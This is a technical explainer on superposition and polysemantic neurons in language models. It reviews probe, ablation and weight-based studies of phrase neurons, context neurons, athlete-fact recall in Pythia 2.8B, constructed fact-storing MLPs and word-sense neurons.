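Each of the three neurons activates more strongly for some other phrase than for "social security", but the sum of their activations exceeds 7 only for "social security". The method works as long as no other phrase strongly activates all three neurons. If each neuron responded strongly to 1% of tokens, independently of the others, all three would respond strongly to the same token only one time in a million. Gurnee and colleagues believe this was the first example of superposition among the neurons of a real language model. They give similar examples for all 21 phrases from layers 1 to 3 of Pythia 1B.

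A feature can also be spread across several neurons because it is rotated relative to them, as in the example of two features at 45 degrees to two neurons. To test for this, Gurnee and colleagues compared the 50 best neurons in each of several early layers of Pythia 1B with the 50 best of many random weighted sums of neurons. The individual neurons predicted the phrases better, which should not have happened if the features pointed in arbitrary directions. The phrase features therefore seem to line up with fairly small groups of neurons.

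The groups may be larger than three. Usually between one and five neurons stood out, but the rest of the top 50 still scored high. As the probes were allowed more neurons, their error fell until they reached a certain number, then leveled off. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that this number may indicate how many neurons the model uses for a phrase, because a later layer benefits from a wide gap between the phrase and everything else.

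### What the probes leave open

A probe with several neurons can succeed even if none of them is mixed. Suppose one neuron responds to any word after "social" and another to the word "security". Their sum is 2 for "social security" and at most 1 otherwise, so a probe with both neurons detects the phrase perfectly, although nothing in the layer has combined the words. This kind of composition doesn't explain the three neurons for "social security", because each of them mostly doesn't respond to passages with only one of the words.

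It is harder to rule out composition from less obvious parts. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a living female soccer player, whom a model could represent with separate neurons for "living", "female" and "plays soccer". The three neurons for "social security" might likewise represent three properties of the phrase that nobody has thought of. The other phrases that activate these neurons seem unrelated, which counts against this explanation, but that is a human judgement. A feature can also be a union, such as "athlete" made up of neurons for particular sports. However, usually only one neuron in a union is active at a time, while the three neurons for "social security" are active together.

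"Almost perfect" separation can still produce many false detections if the phrase is rare. If a phrase occurs at one token in 100,000 and a threshold wrongly accepts one in 100,000 of the other tokens, half of the detections are false. Gurnee and colleagues describe this problem with another neuron, which had an F1 score above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers. Titles accounted for less than half of its activations. Most of the rest were section headings, which were too rare in the test data to affect the score.

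The researchers also add up the three activations themselves. The model could well do the same, because the matrix W₂ multiplies each neuron's activation by a list of outgoing weights and adds the results to the residual stream. If the three lists share a direction, the phrase moves the stream along it much further than any phrase that activates only one of the neurons. Gurnee and colleagues don't report comparing the outgoing weights or ablating the three neurons. Ablation would be a good test, because if the model does add the activations, removing the neurons should damage its predictions after "social security" much more than after phrases that use only one of the three. Shi and colleagues put a successful probe near the lower end of their scale of evidence because it shows that information is present, but only an intervention can show that the network uses it.

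The 21 phrases are too few to prove that a layer with thousands of neurons represents more features than it has neurons. That claim rests on an estimate of how many phrases and names occur in ordinary text. The estimate is plausible, but nobody has listed all the features of even one of these layers.

The effect of model size doesn't settle the question either. Gurnee and colleagues were surprised to find that compound words needed about the same number of neurons in models of all sizes. The largest Pythia model has eight times as many neurons per layer as the smallest, so it might be expected to mix phrases less. They suggest that even the smallest model learns common phrases and that larger ones use their extra neurons for rarer features. If so, neurons remain scarce however large the model gets. Accidental sharing could also explain the result.

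### Large weights and negative biases

Gurnee and colleagues looked for a sign of superposition that doesn't depend on any particular phrase. They started with an idealised network that packs n features into two dimensions, where only one feature is present at a time and always has strength 1. As in the copying network, the output is computed with the same weights as the hidden activations, but now with a bias b:

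ReLU(W Wᵀx + b)

The n feature directions are spaced equally around a circle of radius α. If feature 1 is present, the sum for its own output is α² + b, and the sum for each of its two neighbours on the circle is α² cos(360°/n) + b. For a perfect copy, the first must be 1 and the second 0. This gives

α² = 1/(1 − cos(360°/n)) and b = 1 − α²

The other features are further away on the circle, so their sums are negative and the ReLU removes them. As n grows, the circle has to grow too, so that neighbours stay the same distance apart:

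| Features in two dimensions | Angle between neighbours | Length of each direction (α) | Bias (b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 45° | 1.85 | −2.41 |
| 100 | 3.6° | 22.5 | −506 |
| 1,000 | 0.36° | 225 | −50,660 |

The number of features is unlimited as long as no two occur together. If two features on opposite sides of the circle were both present, they would cancel out and the network would detect neither.

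The construction suggests that layers with a lot of superposition should have large incoming weights and strongly negative biases. To measure this, Gurnee and colleagues multiplied the norm of each neuron's incoming weights by its bias. (The formula they derive for this product is the formula for the bias alone, but the correct product also becomes more negative as n grows.) In all the models, the early layers stood out clearly from the others. From this and the toy models, they conclude that roughly the first quarter of MLP layers use substantially more superposition than the rest.

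The construction only loosely matches the measurement. The idealised network has one output neuron per feature, so features don't share neurons. They share the two hidden dimensions, which resemble the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this and call the weights "suggestive evidence". They expect similar weights when features share neurons too, and think that more sharing in the residual stream may accompany more sharing of neurons.

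Negative biases in early layers also have a simpler explanation. A neuron that detects "social security" by computing ReLU(x + y − 1) needs a negative bias to stay inactive when only one of the two words appears, even if it responds to no other phrase. Larger weights with a more negative bias make the same detector sharper. A layer full of monosemantic phrase neurons could therefore show a similar pattern. The weights are consistent with early layers detecting combinations of tokens, but they are much weaker evidence that those combinations share neurons.

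Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, used a different method that doesn't look at weights. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a layer's activations as a few active features from a large learned set. For each learned feature they calculated its share pᵢ of the total activation, and from these shares an effective number of features:

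F = e^H, where H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Four features with equal shares give F = 4. If one feature has 97% of the activation and three have 1% each, F is about 1.2. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives a measure of superposition. In Pythia 70M, this measure was highest in the early MLP layers and then declined, which agrees with the weight pattern. However, the measure depends on which features the autoencoder learns, and the result comes from a model that Gurnee and colleagues had already studied.

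### The French neuron

Gurnee and colleagues expected some features to have their own neurons, and thought the language of a text was a likely case. Language affects the prediction of almost every token, so interference would hurt many predictions. It can also occur alongside any number of other features, which makes sharing a neuron harder.

They trained one-neuron probes on average activations over whole passages to predict the natural language, the programming language or the source of the text. They also recorded the best neurons' activations on every token, because an average can't distinguish a neuron for French from one for French nouns. In several models they found neurons that were active almost only in French, in one programming language or in patent documents. They call these context neurons, and most are in the middle layers. One in layer 6 of Pythia 1B responds to the word "return"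 in the programming language Go but not in other programming languages. A later layer could use such a neuron to decide between two meanings of a token, much like the context neuron in the example of cats and cars.

Gurnee and colleagues ablated neurons by setting them to zero, one at a time, on every token. They then measured the model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token. In Pythia 70M, ablating one French neuron raised the loss on French passages by 8% on average and barely affected other languages. In Pythia 6.9B, ablating a French neuron raised the loss on French passages by only 0.2%.

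The effect may be smaller in the large model because it has about 43 times as many neurons, so each contributes less. The large model may also have several neurons for French, or recognise French in other ways when one neuron is missing. A monosemantic neuron isn't necessarily the only neuron for its feature. If several neurons respond only to French, the feature is distributed across them even though none of them is mixed, as with the three neurons for "dog" in the four-way table.

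It is also very hard to show that a neuron is monosemantic. The French neuron responds to French names in texts in other languages, and many of the code neurons are inactive in comments, so "French" and "code" are only approximate descriptions. A rare second feature could also go unnoticed. If it occurred at one token in a million, and ablating the neuron raised the loss there by 5, the average loss would rise by only 0.000005. Gurnee and colleagues say that the context neurons appear to be monosemantic but that their methods cannot prove it conclusively.

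We should therefore be careful when comparing early and middle layers. Ablations show that the model uses its context neurons, while the evidence for shared phrase neurons comes from probes and weights. The two groups of neurons also came from searches for different kinds of features, so the middle layers may contain many mixed neurons that a search for languages would miss.

### Evidence from newer models

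No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the compound-word experiment on newer models. Gurnee and colleagues thought their basic findings would probably hold for much larger models such as GPT-4, although all seven models they studied came from one family and were trained on the same data.

*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) uses the most similar method. It applies k-sparse probes to twelve models to compare ordinary MLP layers with mixture-of-experts layers, which send each token through only a few of many separate blocks. The hypothesis is that this routing reduces the pressure for superposition. The 58 concepts cover parts of speech, mathematical typesetting, code and types of text, but not compound words.

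Later evidence supports detokenization itself. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) reports that some aspects of the process are visible in a model's weights without running the model on any text. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, tested the process causally with activation patching, which means copying activations from one run of a model into another and observing the effect. In Llama2-7B, an open model from Meta, they traced the assembly of English words to two steps in layer 1. Attention brings information about the earlier pieces of the word to its last piece, and the MLP layer combines it with information about the last piece, as detecting a phrase with a single neuron also requires.

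Busigin and Pinter found the same two steps in twelve models from eight families. The process took one to five layers in models that encode token positions by rotation, as Pythia does, and five to ten in models that learn a separate code for each position. These experiments concern pieces of words and whole model components, so they don't show whether the MLP layers use mixed neurons or how many neurons carry each word.

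Other work finds mixed neurons in newer models but doesn't test for distributed features. *NeuronScope* (2026) describes a neuron in layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B whose activating texts form several well-separated groups by meaning. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) warns that responses to the same word in different contexts can distort measures of superposition. The compound-word probes largely avoid this problem because two fifths of their passages end in the second word of the compound without containing the whole phrase.

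Mixing also occurs in later layers. *DUNE* (2026) gives three examples from layer 16 of Gemma 3 270M, a small model from Google. One neuron responds to both web page styling and conversational prose, and another responds to chemical, biological and software-related texts. The examples were chosen for illustration, so they don't show whether mixing is more or less common in layer 16 than in the first layers.

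Context neurons also appear in the first layer of some models. *Positional kernels of attention heads* identifies neurons in the first layer of GPT-2 Small that respond to high-level properties of the surrounding text. Some attention heads spread their attention widely and depend little on what each token is, so together they produce a rough summary of the preceding words. The first MLP layer can use this summary. In Pythia, the first MLP layer runs in parallel with attention and doesn't receive the summary, so the architecture may explain part of the difference in how early context neurons appear.

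## Athletes' names and their sports in Pythia 2.8B

Pythia 2.8B continues the text "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". To do this, it has to combine the two tokens of the name, as it does for "social security", and then recall a fact about the person. *Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023), by a team at Google DeepMind, tried to explain this recall neuron by neuron. The team expected facts, like phrases, to share neurons heavily, because there are always more of them to learn and two names can't end at the same token. They found no explanation at the level of neurons, but they ruled out the simplest one.

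### From a language model to five MLP layers

The Google DeepMind team started with several thousand athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. They kept the 1,500 for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%, so the model is right about all of them. A few may be lucky guesses, although the threshold makes this less likely. Each prompt began with an example about the golfer Tiger Woods, which leads the model to answer with a sport without favouring any of the three.

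The recall has three stages. Attention layers 0 and 1 copy information about the first name to the position of the surname. MLP layers then turn the combined name into a representation from which a weighted sum can read the sport. Later attention heads, above all head 20 in layer 16, carry the sport to the end of the prompt. The team removed the rest of the model step by step and measured how often it still gave the right sport:

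| Version of the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full model | 100% |
| A linear probe replaces everything from layer 16 on | 98% |
| Also without the text before the name and without attention from layer 2 on, read after layer 6 | 85% |
| Also without MLP layer 1 | 81% |
| Two-token names only, with the representations of the two tokens simply added | 86% |

The last row covers fewer athletes, so it isn't comparable with the others. The team built the probe from the weights of head 20 instead of training it on examples. The probe therefore extracts the same information as that head, which is better evidence that the model uses this information than a trained probe could give.

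This leaves MLP layers 2 to 6, with 51,200 neurons in total. Their input is the sum of one list of numbers for the first name and another for the surname. Their output gives a score for each of the three sports.

### Why the lookup needs an AND

Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan play basketball, but someone called Michael Duncan need not. As in the lever task, a weighted sum of the input can't make this distinction, because its scores s always satisfy

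s(Michael Jordan) + s(Tim Duncan) = s(Michael Duncan) + s(Tim Jordan)

If the two real players score 3 each, at least one of the invented names must score 3 or more. Similarly, a ReLU neuron that takes the names directly as input and is active for both real players is also active for Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan.

The AND formula, here ReLU(Michael + Jordan − 1), picks out one player, but using it for every athlete would take one neuron each. The Google DeepMind team considered two ways to use fewer neurons.

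In *single-step detokenization*, each neuron serves several athletes and each athlete uses several neurons. One neuron might compute

ReLU(Michael + Tim + Jordan + Duncan − 1)

One neuron responds to Michael Jordan, another real player, and two invented names, including "Michael Duncan". Other neurons group Michael Jordan with different athletes, so "Michael Duncan" activates only some of the neurons that "Michael Jordan" does. Each neuron adds all the known facts about the athletes it responds to into the residual stream. Every neuron that responds to Michael Jordan adds the facts about him, so those facts add up. Only a few of these neurons add facts about any one of the other athletes, so those facts stay weak.

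In *hash and lookup*, the early layers give every full name its own direction, almost orthogonal to all the others even if the names share a part. The term comes from hash functions in computing, whose outputs look random. Later layers then look up the facts. For example, suppose the early layers represent Michael Jordan as (1, 0, 0, 0), Tim Duncan as (0, 1, 0, 0), Michael Duncan as (0, 0, 1, 0) and Tim Jordan as (0, 0, 0, 1). A single neuron with the weights (1, 1, 0, 0) responds to the names of the two real players but not to the two invented ones.

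| Question | Single-step detokenization | Hash and lookup |
|---|---|---|
| Do the later MLP layers use the results of earlier ones? | No, one layer could do all the work | Yes |
| Do the same neurons matter for every fact about an athlete? | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Where does the AND happen? | In the neurons that write the facts | In earlier neurons |
| Do the early layers treat unknown names differently? | No prediction | No |
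| When does the sport become readable? | No prediction | Suddenly, when the lookup begins |

The team stated both hypotheses in an extreme form so that experiments could refute them, and didn't expect either to be exactly right.

### Tests of single-step detokenization

To test whether the MLP layers depend on one another, the team cut the connection between each pair. They replaced what the later layer receives from the earlier one with its average, but left the earlier layer's contribution to the attention heads intact. Performance fell significantly, especially when they cut connections from layer 2. This counts against single-step detokenization, but layer 2 might do something trivial, such as doubling the surname's part of the sum, and layer 3 might rely on the doubled version. Cutting the connection would then lower performance even though layer 2 had looked nothing up.

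Another experiment used nine facts about Michael Jordan that the model gets right, including his league, his shirt number, the state where he went to college and the film *Space Jam*. The researchers replaced the activation of each neuron in layers 2 to 6, one at a time, with its average over all the athletes. For each fact, they recorded how much this changed the probability of the right answer. If the same neurons retrieve every fact, a neuron that matters for Jordan's team should also matter for his shirt number. But the correlations between facts were very low, except for a moderate one between the year he joined the NBA and the year he played at the Olympics, perhaps because both answers are years. This makes it unlikely that each neuron writes all of the model's stored information about him, although the evidence comes from a single athlete and other neurons may compensate when one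 is replaced.

The team also measured which neurons compute the AND. They defined the non-linear excess of a neuron as

E(Michael Jordan) − E(Michael, other surname) − E(other first name, Jordan) + E(neither)

where E is the average activation for names of that kind. The excess is 0 for a weighted sum of the two names, 1 for an AND and −1 for an OR. The averages came from about 10,000 combinations of roughly 100 first names and 100 surnames.

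An excess after the nonlinearity doesn't show that the neuron produced it, since the neuron may have received an AND from an earlier layer. The team therefore compared the excess before and after the nonlinearity. The following invented numbers, with a ReLU in place of Pythia's GELU, show the difference:

| Name | Computes the AND: before | Computes the AND: after | Passes it on: before | Passes it on: after |
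|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Michael, other surname | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other first name, Jordan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Non-linear excess | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For each athlete, the team multiplied each neuron's increase in excess by the neuron's direct effect on the sport through head 20, added up the results, and divided the sum by the total excess that reaches the probe. If detokenization happened in a single step, this ratio would be close to 100%, because the neurons that write the sport would also compute the AND. The median was about 23%, so most of the effect must pass through at least one intermediate step.

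The calculation required several debatable choices, such as counting only neurons whose excess increased and treating a negative excess before the nonlinearity as zero. The team reports that other choices gave similar results and never brought the ratio close to 1, but they are wary of relying heavily on such a complicated measure. Together with the other two experiments, the result is strong evidence against single-step detokenization in its simple form. Some neurons may still combine tokens this way and each write a few facts.

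### Tests of hash and lookup

Pure hashing is also wrong. If the model first turned each name into a hash, which contains no information about the sport, a linear probe on the residual stream should do no better than chance until the lookup begins. But probes trained on 80% of the names and tested on the rest were about 50% accurate before layer 2, compared with 33% by chance, because some names hint at a sport on their own. Accuracy then rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer, with a larger step between layers 4 and 5, so layer 5 may specialise in lookup to some extent.

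The MLP layers also produced larger outputs for known names than for unknown ones, which the team made by recombining athletes' first names and surnames. If the early layers only hashed names, they would treat known and unknown names alike.

The team then tested whether the layers break up the sum of first name and surname, as hashing requires. If a layer's output were a weighted sum of its inputs, the midpoint between its outputs for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would equal the midpoint for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. They measured the distance between these two midpoints and divided it by the distance they got after replacing the swapped names with two arbitrary unknown names. A ratio of 0 means the layer has kept the sum intact, and a ratio of 1 means the midpoint for the swapped names is no closer than the midpoint for arbitrary ones.

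Most of the MLP outputs scored between 0.6 and 0.7. Layers with randomly shuffled weights scored 0.2 to 0.4, so the trained layers break up the sum more than nonlinearity alone would. In the residual stream, which still contains the original input, the score rose from about 0.3 after layer 2 to 0.5 after layer 6.

This agrees with hashing, but a layer of AND neurons that wrote the facts directly would break up the sum too. The Google DeepMind team favour a partial version of hash and lookup, in which the early layers mostly separate names but already carry some information about the sport, which later layers strengthen. They admit that this version is extremely hard to refute, since it allows both gradual and sudden changes.

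### The baseball neuron

Most of the computation is spread across many neurons, but one neuron, number 6045 in layer 5 (L5N6045), responds more to baseball players than to other athletes. Its ROC AUC is 89.3%, which means that a randomly chosen baseball player activates it more than a randomly chosen other athlete 89.3% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The neuron also affects the model's answers. Through head 20, it raises the score for baseball and lowers the score for football. The team removed it from the full model and measured the loss on baseball players:

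| Neuron 6045 | Loss | Equivalent probability of "baseball" |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.167 | 85% |
| Replaced by its average | 0.284 | 75% |
| Set to zero | 0.559 | 57% |

The last column converts each loss L to the probability e^−L. Removing one neuron out of 51,200 therefore changes the prediction considerably, but the model still gives "baseball" a high probability for most players, so other neurons must also represent the feature.

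The neuron might recognise individual players, or it might amplify a "baseball" signal from earlier layers. Its incoming weights point partly in the same direction as its outgoing weights, so it does some amplifying. Their cosine similarity is 0.456, where identical directions score 1 and random ones in a stream of 2,560 dimensions typically score about 0.02. When the team removed this direction and two others connected with the baseball score from the neuron's input, its ROC AUC for picking out baseball players fell only from 88.7% to 83%. Most of this ability comes from other information in the input, which could be about individual names or could be a "baseball" signal that the earlier layers represent in a different direction.

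The team later realised that one of their experiments hadn't removed all the information that the athletes' representations share, and they published it as a warning to others. For each athlete, they had removed from the residual stream everything that could be written as a combination of the other athletes' representations. The neuron still had a ROC AUC of about 60%, which suggested that it recognises something unique to each player. But if each player's representation is a common "baseball" direction plus a lot of individual noise, even 1,500 noisy examples don't capture the common direction exactly, and some of it remains.

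Neuron 6045 probably has other meanings too. In news articles it responded to text about baseball and, to some extent, other sports such as cricket. On Wikipedia it also responded to "External" in the heading "External links" and to "goal" in "football goalkeeping". A reader of the post suggested that it responds to "goal" because it lowers the score for American football, and a goalkeeper is a sign that "football" means soccer. The Google DeepMind team's own results make this plausible. It wouldn't explain "External", but the team couldn't identify the article that word came from, which might have been about baseball. They consider the neuron fairly likely to be polysemantic but didn't investigate it in detail. If they are right, it belongs in the bottom row of the four-way table, since it represents several features and shares "baseball" with other neurons.

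### What the study failed to explain

Nanda and his co-authors tried to describe how the weights of layers 2 to 6 turn a name into a sport, but say they mostly failed. They can identify the layers involved and their inputs and outputs, but not what most of the neurons contribute. In a later review of the project, Nanda called the results "fairly negative" and recommended other approaches to interpretability.

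The team thinks the model's recall of athletes' sports may be hard to interpret because of the task. Knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball doesn't help the model work out that George Brett plays baseball, so it has to memorise each fact separately. A network that follows a general rule needs to represent the rule's intermediate results, which researchers can look for. There may be no such results between the name and a rough version of the answer in a network that memorises. The team also trained small networks to memorise arbitrary labels for pairs of integers, and found these networks no easier to interpret even though the team knew all the data. These experiments weren't published in detail, so it is hard to judge how thorough they were.

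The failure may not extend to tasks that do follow a rule. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a circuit of only about 100 MLP neurons for subject-verb agreement.

The division into stages still holds. Nanda and colleagues propose treating the early MLP layers as a table of "multi-token embeddings", which provides a representation for each whole name, just as the model's first step provides one for each token. Later layers can extract the sport, and probably other attributes, from this representation with a weighted sum. Researchers could then study how the model uses facts without knowing how it looks them up. The evidence comes mainly from athletes' sports, and the team expect more complicated kinds of recall to work differently.

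To find where a fact is stored, one reader suggested retraining the five layers with a different sport for one athlete and seeing which weights change. Nanda replied that this can't distinguish editing the original fact from adding a new one in another layer that cancels it.

### MLPs built to store facts

In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues at Stanford built MLPs whose weights they could calculate, instead of interpreting a trained network. They describe a fact as a link between two lists of numbers, a key such as "France" and a value such as "Paris". An MLP stores the fact if its output for the key has a larger inner product with the correct value than with any other value. A language model chooses its next token in a similar way.

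Counting the possible sets of facts gives a minimum size for a network that stores them. With K keys and V possible values, there are V^K possible sets, and specifying one takes K log₂ V bits, or about 2,400 bits for 1,500 athletes and three sports. If each weight can hold only a fixed number of bits, the number of weights must grow at least in proportion to K log V.

The construction from *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) reaches this rate. It uses a gated MLP, in which each neuron computes two weighted sums of the input, passes one through a nonlinearity, and multiplies the results. *Our In-House Recipe for Juicy, Fact-Stuffed MLPs* uses a small example to show how one neuron can serve many keys. Each key has a 1 in position i, a −1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. With three positions there are six keys, and the MLP needs only three neurons to map each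 key to any number h(i, j) we choose.

The ReLU turns the key (1, −1, 0) into (1, 0, 0), so only neuron 1 is active. This neuron's other weights are (0, −h(1,2), −h(1,3)), and their dot product with the key is h(1,2), as required. The key (1, 0, −1) activates the same neuron but gives h(1,3). With 100 positions, 100 neurons can store 9,900 such numbers, 99 on each neuron. Each key uses one neuron, which it shares with many other keys, as in the third row of the four-way table.

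For more general keys, the construction sets the weights inside the nonlinearity at random and finds the rest by solving a system of linear equations. Each fact usually depends on many neurons as a result. To use fewer weights, the MLP first produces a short code, whose length grows only with the logarithm of the number of values, and then expands it. Dugan and colleagues prove that this works for almost all sets of keys, provided the values are far enough apart to distinguish. Values closer together require more weights.

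Garcia, Liu and colleagues, in *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, present a simpler construction from July 2026. It chooses two matrices A and G at random and multiplies their outputs neuron by neuron, so the activations for an input x are φ(x) = (Ax) ⊙ (Gx). The outgoing weights are a sum over all F facts, with no training and no equations to solve:

B = (1/F) Σᵢ vᵢφ(kᵢ)ᵀ

where kᵢ is the key of fact i and vᵢ is its value. For a query q, the output is a mixture of all the stored values, and the weight of each value is the similarity between φ(kᵢ) and φ(q).

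With suitable scaling, this similarity is on average (kᵢ·q)², so squaring suppresses keys that only slightly resemble the query. Suppose each name is the sum of a first-name direction and a surname direction, scaled to length 1, and all these directions are at right angles. "Michael Jordan" and "Michael Smith" then have an inner product of 0.5. A query for Michael Jordan retrieves his own sport with a weight of 1 and Michael Smith's with a weight of 0.25. But five baseball players called Michael would together outweigh Jordan's basketball. The best storage rate therefore applies only when keys and values are spread evenly in all directions.

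*MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) reports that this construction needs 10 to 104 times fewer weights than earlier ones to store the same number of facts. It still needs 6 to 10 times as many weights as an MLP trained by gradient descent, the usual method. It also works inside a transformer block, where attention supplies only an approximate key, as long as the error in the key is small enough.

These results prove that an MLP can store facts at the best possible rate, but they don't show that trained models store them the same way. The 2025 and 2026 constructions calculate their weights differently and reach the same rate, so we can't tell from the rate which method a model uses. Trained MLPs also need fewer weights than the Hebbian construction, so they may arrange them more efficiently. Pythia's lookup takes several layers that depend on one another, whereas each construction uses a single layer.

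The transformers in these experiments were also much simpler than a real language model. To make a one-layer transformer use the 2025 MLPs, Dugan and colleagues had to remove the residual connections and freeze parts of attention, so that the model couldn't bypass the MLP or store the facts elsewhere. They could then replace one trained MLP with another and get the new facts immediately, with almost no effect on other predictions. This exchange isn't possible in a pretrained model, because it has no single MLP that holds only one set of facts.

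The Hebbian construction supports one suspicion of the Google DeepMind team. We know every weight in it and can calculate how it recalls each fact. Yet its neurons have no individual meanings, because their incoming weights are random and nearly every neuron takes part in every fact. If Pythia's lookup is anything like this, describing its neurons one by one would explain very little. Garcia and colleagues list pretrained models as an open question. One could test the similarity by building such an MLP from Pythia's own representations of names and checking whether it makes the same mistakes as layers 2 to 6 on invented names such as Michael Duncan.

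## Neurons that respond to every sense of a word

Whether a neuron is polysemantic depends on whether its features are really unrelated, and in language models this is easy to get wrong. Suppose a neuron is active on the word "bank" in texts about money and in texts about rivers. The two meanings have nothing to do with each other, so the neuron looks mixed. But it may simply detect the word "bank", which is one feature. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, a paper from April 2026, Iyad Ait Hou and Rebecca Hwa tried to measure how much apparent mixing has this cause. (Polysemy is the linguists' term for a word having several meanings, or senses.)

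### Neurons for single words

Some neurons detect words regardless of meaning. In *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023), Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis searched for them in OPT, a family of Meta models with up to 66 billion parameters. They called a neuron a token detector if at most five tokens accounted for 95% of its activations and it was active at least 95% of the time when one of those tokens occurred, whatever came before. The largest model had 5,351 token detectors, which is few given that each layer has more than 35,000 neurons. Most responded to variants of one word, such as "title", "titles" and "Title". Single-word neurons were also the most common type in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), a study of neurons that recur in models trained from different random weights.

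Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers can give such features their own neurons because the number of tokens is limited. In some early layers of the largest model, more than 70% of neurons were never active on over 20 million tokens of text. This seems to conflict with the finding that neurons in Pythia's early layers each respond to many phrases, especially as OPT also has dedicated neurons for some two- and three-token sequences. Both findings could be right, since there are far more phrases than tokens, and the inactive neurons may respond to phrases too rare to appear in the test data.

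### Comparing pairs of sentences

Ait Hou and Hwa compared activations for four kinds of sentence pair, which differ in whether the two sentences share a word and whether they share a meaning. The similarities in this table are invented:

| Word | Sense | Example | Similarity of activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | "Bank" in two texts about money | 0.60 |
| Same | Different | "Bank" for money and for a river | 0.50 |
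| Different | Same | "Bank" and "lender" | 0.30 |
| Different | Different | "Bank" and "violin" | 0.20 |

The lexical ratio is the difference between the two middle rows, divided by the difference between the first and last rows. Here the ratio is (0.50 − 0.30)/(0.60 − 0.20) = 0.5. A positive ratio means that sharing a word makes activations more alike than sharing a meaning does.

In this example, sharing a word adds 0.3 to the similarity and sharing a meaning adds 0.1, so the word accounts for 75% of the total increase. This share is different from the ratio. If the two effects are additive, a ratio of R corresponds to a share of (1 + R)/2.

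The sentences came from SemCor, a collection in which people had labelled the sense of each word. Ait Hou and Hwa chose 407 nouns and verbs with clearly different senses, with about ten sentences per sense on average, and recorded the MLP neurons at the last token of the word. They tested every layer of nine models. For six of them, they give both the ratio in the first layer and the lowest ratio in any layer:

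| Model | Layers | First layer | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 12 | 0.66 | 0.21 |
| ELECTRA-base | 12 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| GPT-2 | 12 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 24 | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 0.91 | 0.29 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 40 | 0.91 | 0.25 |

The other three were Pythia 1B, Pythia 6.9B and LLaMA-2-70B. The ratio for LLaMA-2-70B averaged 0.45 over its 80 layers. If the effects are additive, the word accounts for 83% to 96% of the increase in similarity in the first layer and at least 60% in every other layer of these six models. The effects are nearly additive, with a discrepancy below 0.04 in every model. But in LLaMA-2-70B the two middle conditions differed by only 0.041, so its ratio is less certain.

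The first layers should have high ratios because a model starts by turning each token into a fixed list of numbers, which is the same for both senses of "bank". In GPT-2, this list alone gives a ratio of 0.71. The ratio rises to 0.74 in the first MLP layer and falls to 0.63 in the next. Ait Hou and Hwa take the small rise as evidence that the model amplifies the effect of the word. But the model mostly reduces this effect over the rest of the network.

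Most of these models also process text from left to right. At "bank" in "The bank was steep", they have not yet processed "steep", so they can't use it to determine which sense is meant. BERT and ELECTRA process the whole sentence at once, yet their lowest ratios are only slightly lower, so reading direction explains at most part of the effect.

### Sense-selective and sense-blind neurons

The lexical ratio compares whole layers and doesn't show what any one neuron does. For individual neurons, Ait Hou and Hwa use a sense-selectivity index, which divides the difference between a neuron's average activations for two senses by its standard deviation within each sense. Two invented neurons show how it works:

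| Neuron | Average for money | Average for rivers | Standard deviation | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| B | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 |

A neuron is sense-selective if its index is above 2, like neuron A. A neuron is sense-blind if its index is below 0.5 and its activation is above the median, like neuron B. In each layer of the four smallest models, fewer than 1% of neurons were selective, and some of these may have scored above 2 by chance. With five sentences per sense, the minimum in the study, about 1.3% of neurons with no real preference would do so if their activations were normally distributed.

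A sense-blind neuron might respond to many words, such as all nouns, rather than to one in particular. Ait Hou and Hwa therefore ran a separate search, without sense labels, for form detectors, which are neurons that respond consistently to one word and more strongly to it than to others. In GPT-2, 67.3% of the form detectors were sense-blind and 0.1% were sense-selective.

Ait Hou and Hwa don't say what share of all neurons is sense-blind, so we can't tell whether 67.3% is unusually high. Although the search doesn't use sense labels, it favours sense-blind neurons because of how it measures consistency. It divides the standard deviation of a neuron's activation over all the word's sentences by the average activation, then subtracts the result from 1. If the two senses are equally common, neuron A has a consistency of 0.09, because its activation changes with the sense, while neuron B scores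 0.65.

Linear probes predicted a word's sense correctly 91.1% of the time from selective neurons, 68.9% from random ones and 41.9% from blind ones. These figures exaggerate the differences between the groups if the researchers chose the neurons using the same sentences on which they tested the probes. The probes identified the word itself about equally well from all three groups, around 85% of the time, so word identity is spread across the layer rather than concentrated in the blind neurons.

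Ait Hou and Hwa also replaced groups of 142 neurons in GPT-2 with their average activations, and measured the change in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. The averages over 53 words were:

| Replaced neurons | Change for sense A | Change for sense B |
|---|---|---|
| Selective for sense A | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| Selective for sense B | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Sense-blind | −0.07 | +0.17 |
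| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

Selective neurons mattered mainly for their own sense, but this result is clear only for sense B. For sense A, replacing random neurons changed the perplexity more than replacing the selective neurons did. In a related test, replacing selective neurons lowered the model's accuracy at telling senses apart by 8 percentage points, from 73%, while replacing blind neurons lowered it by less than 1 point.

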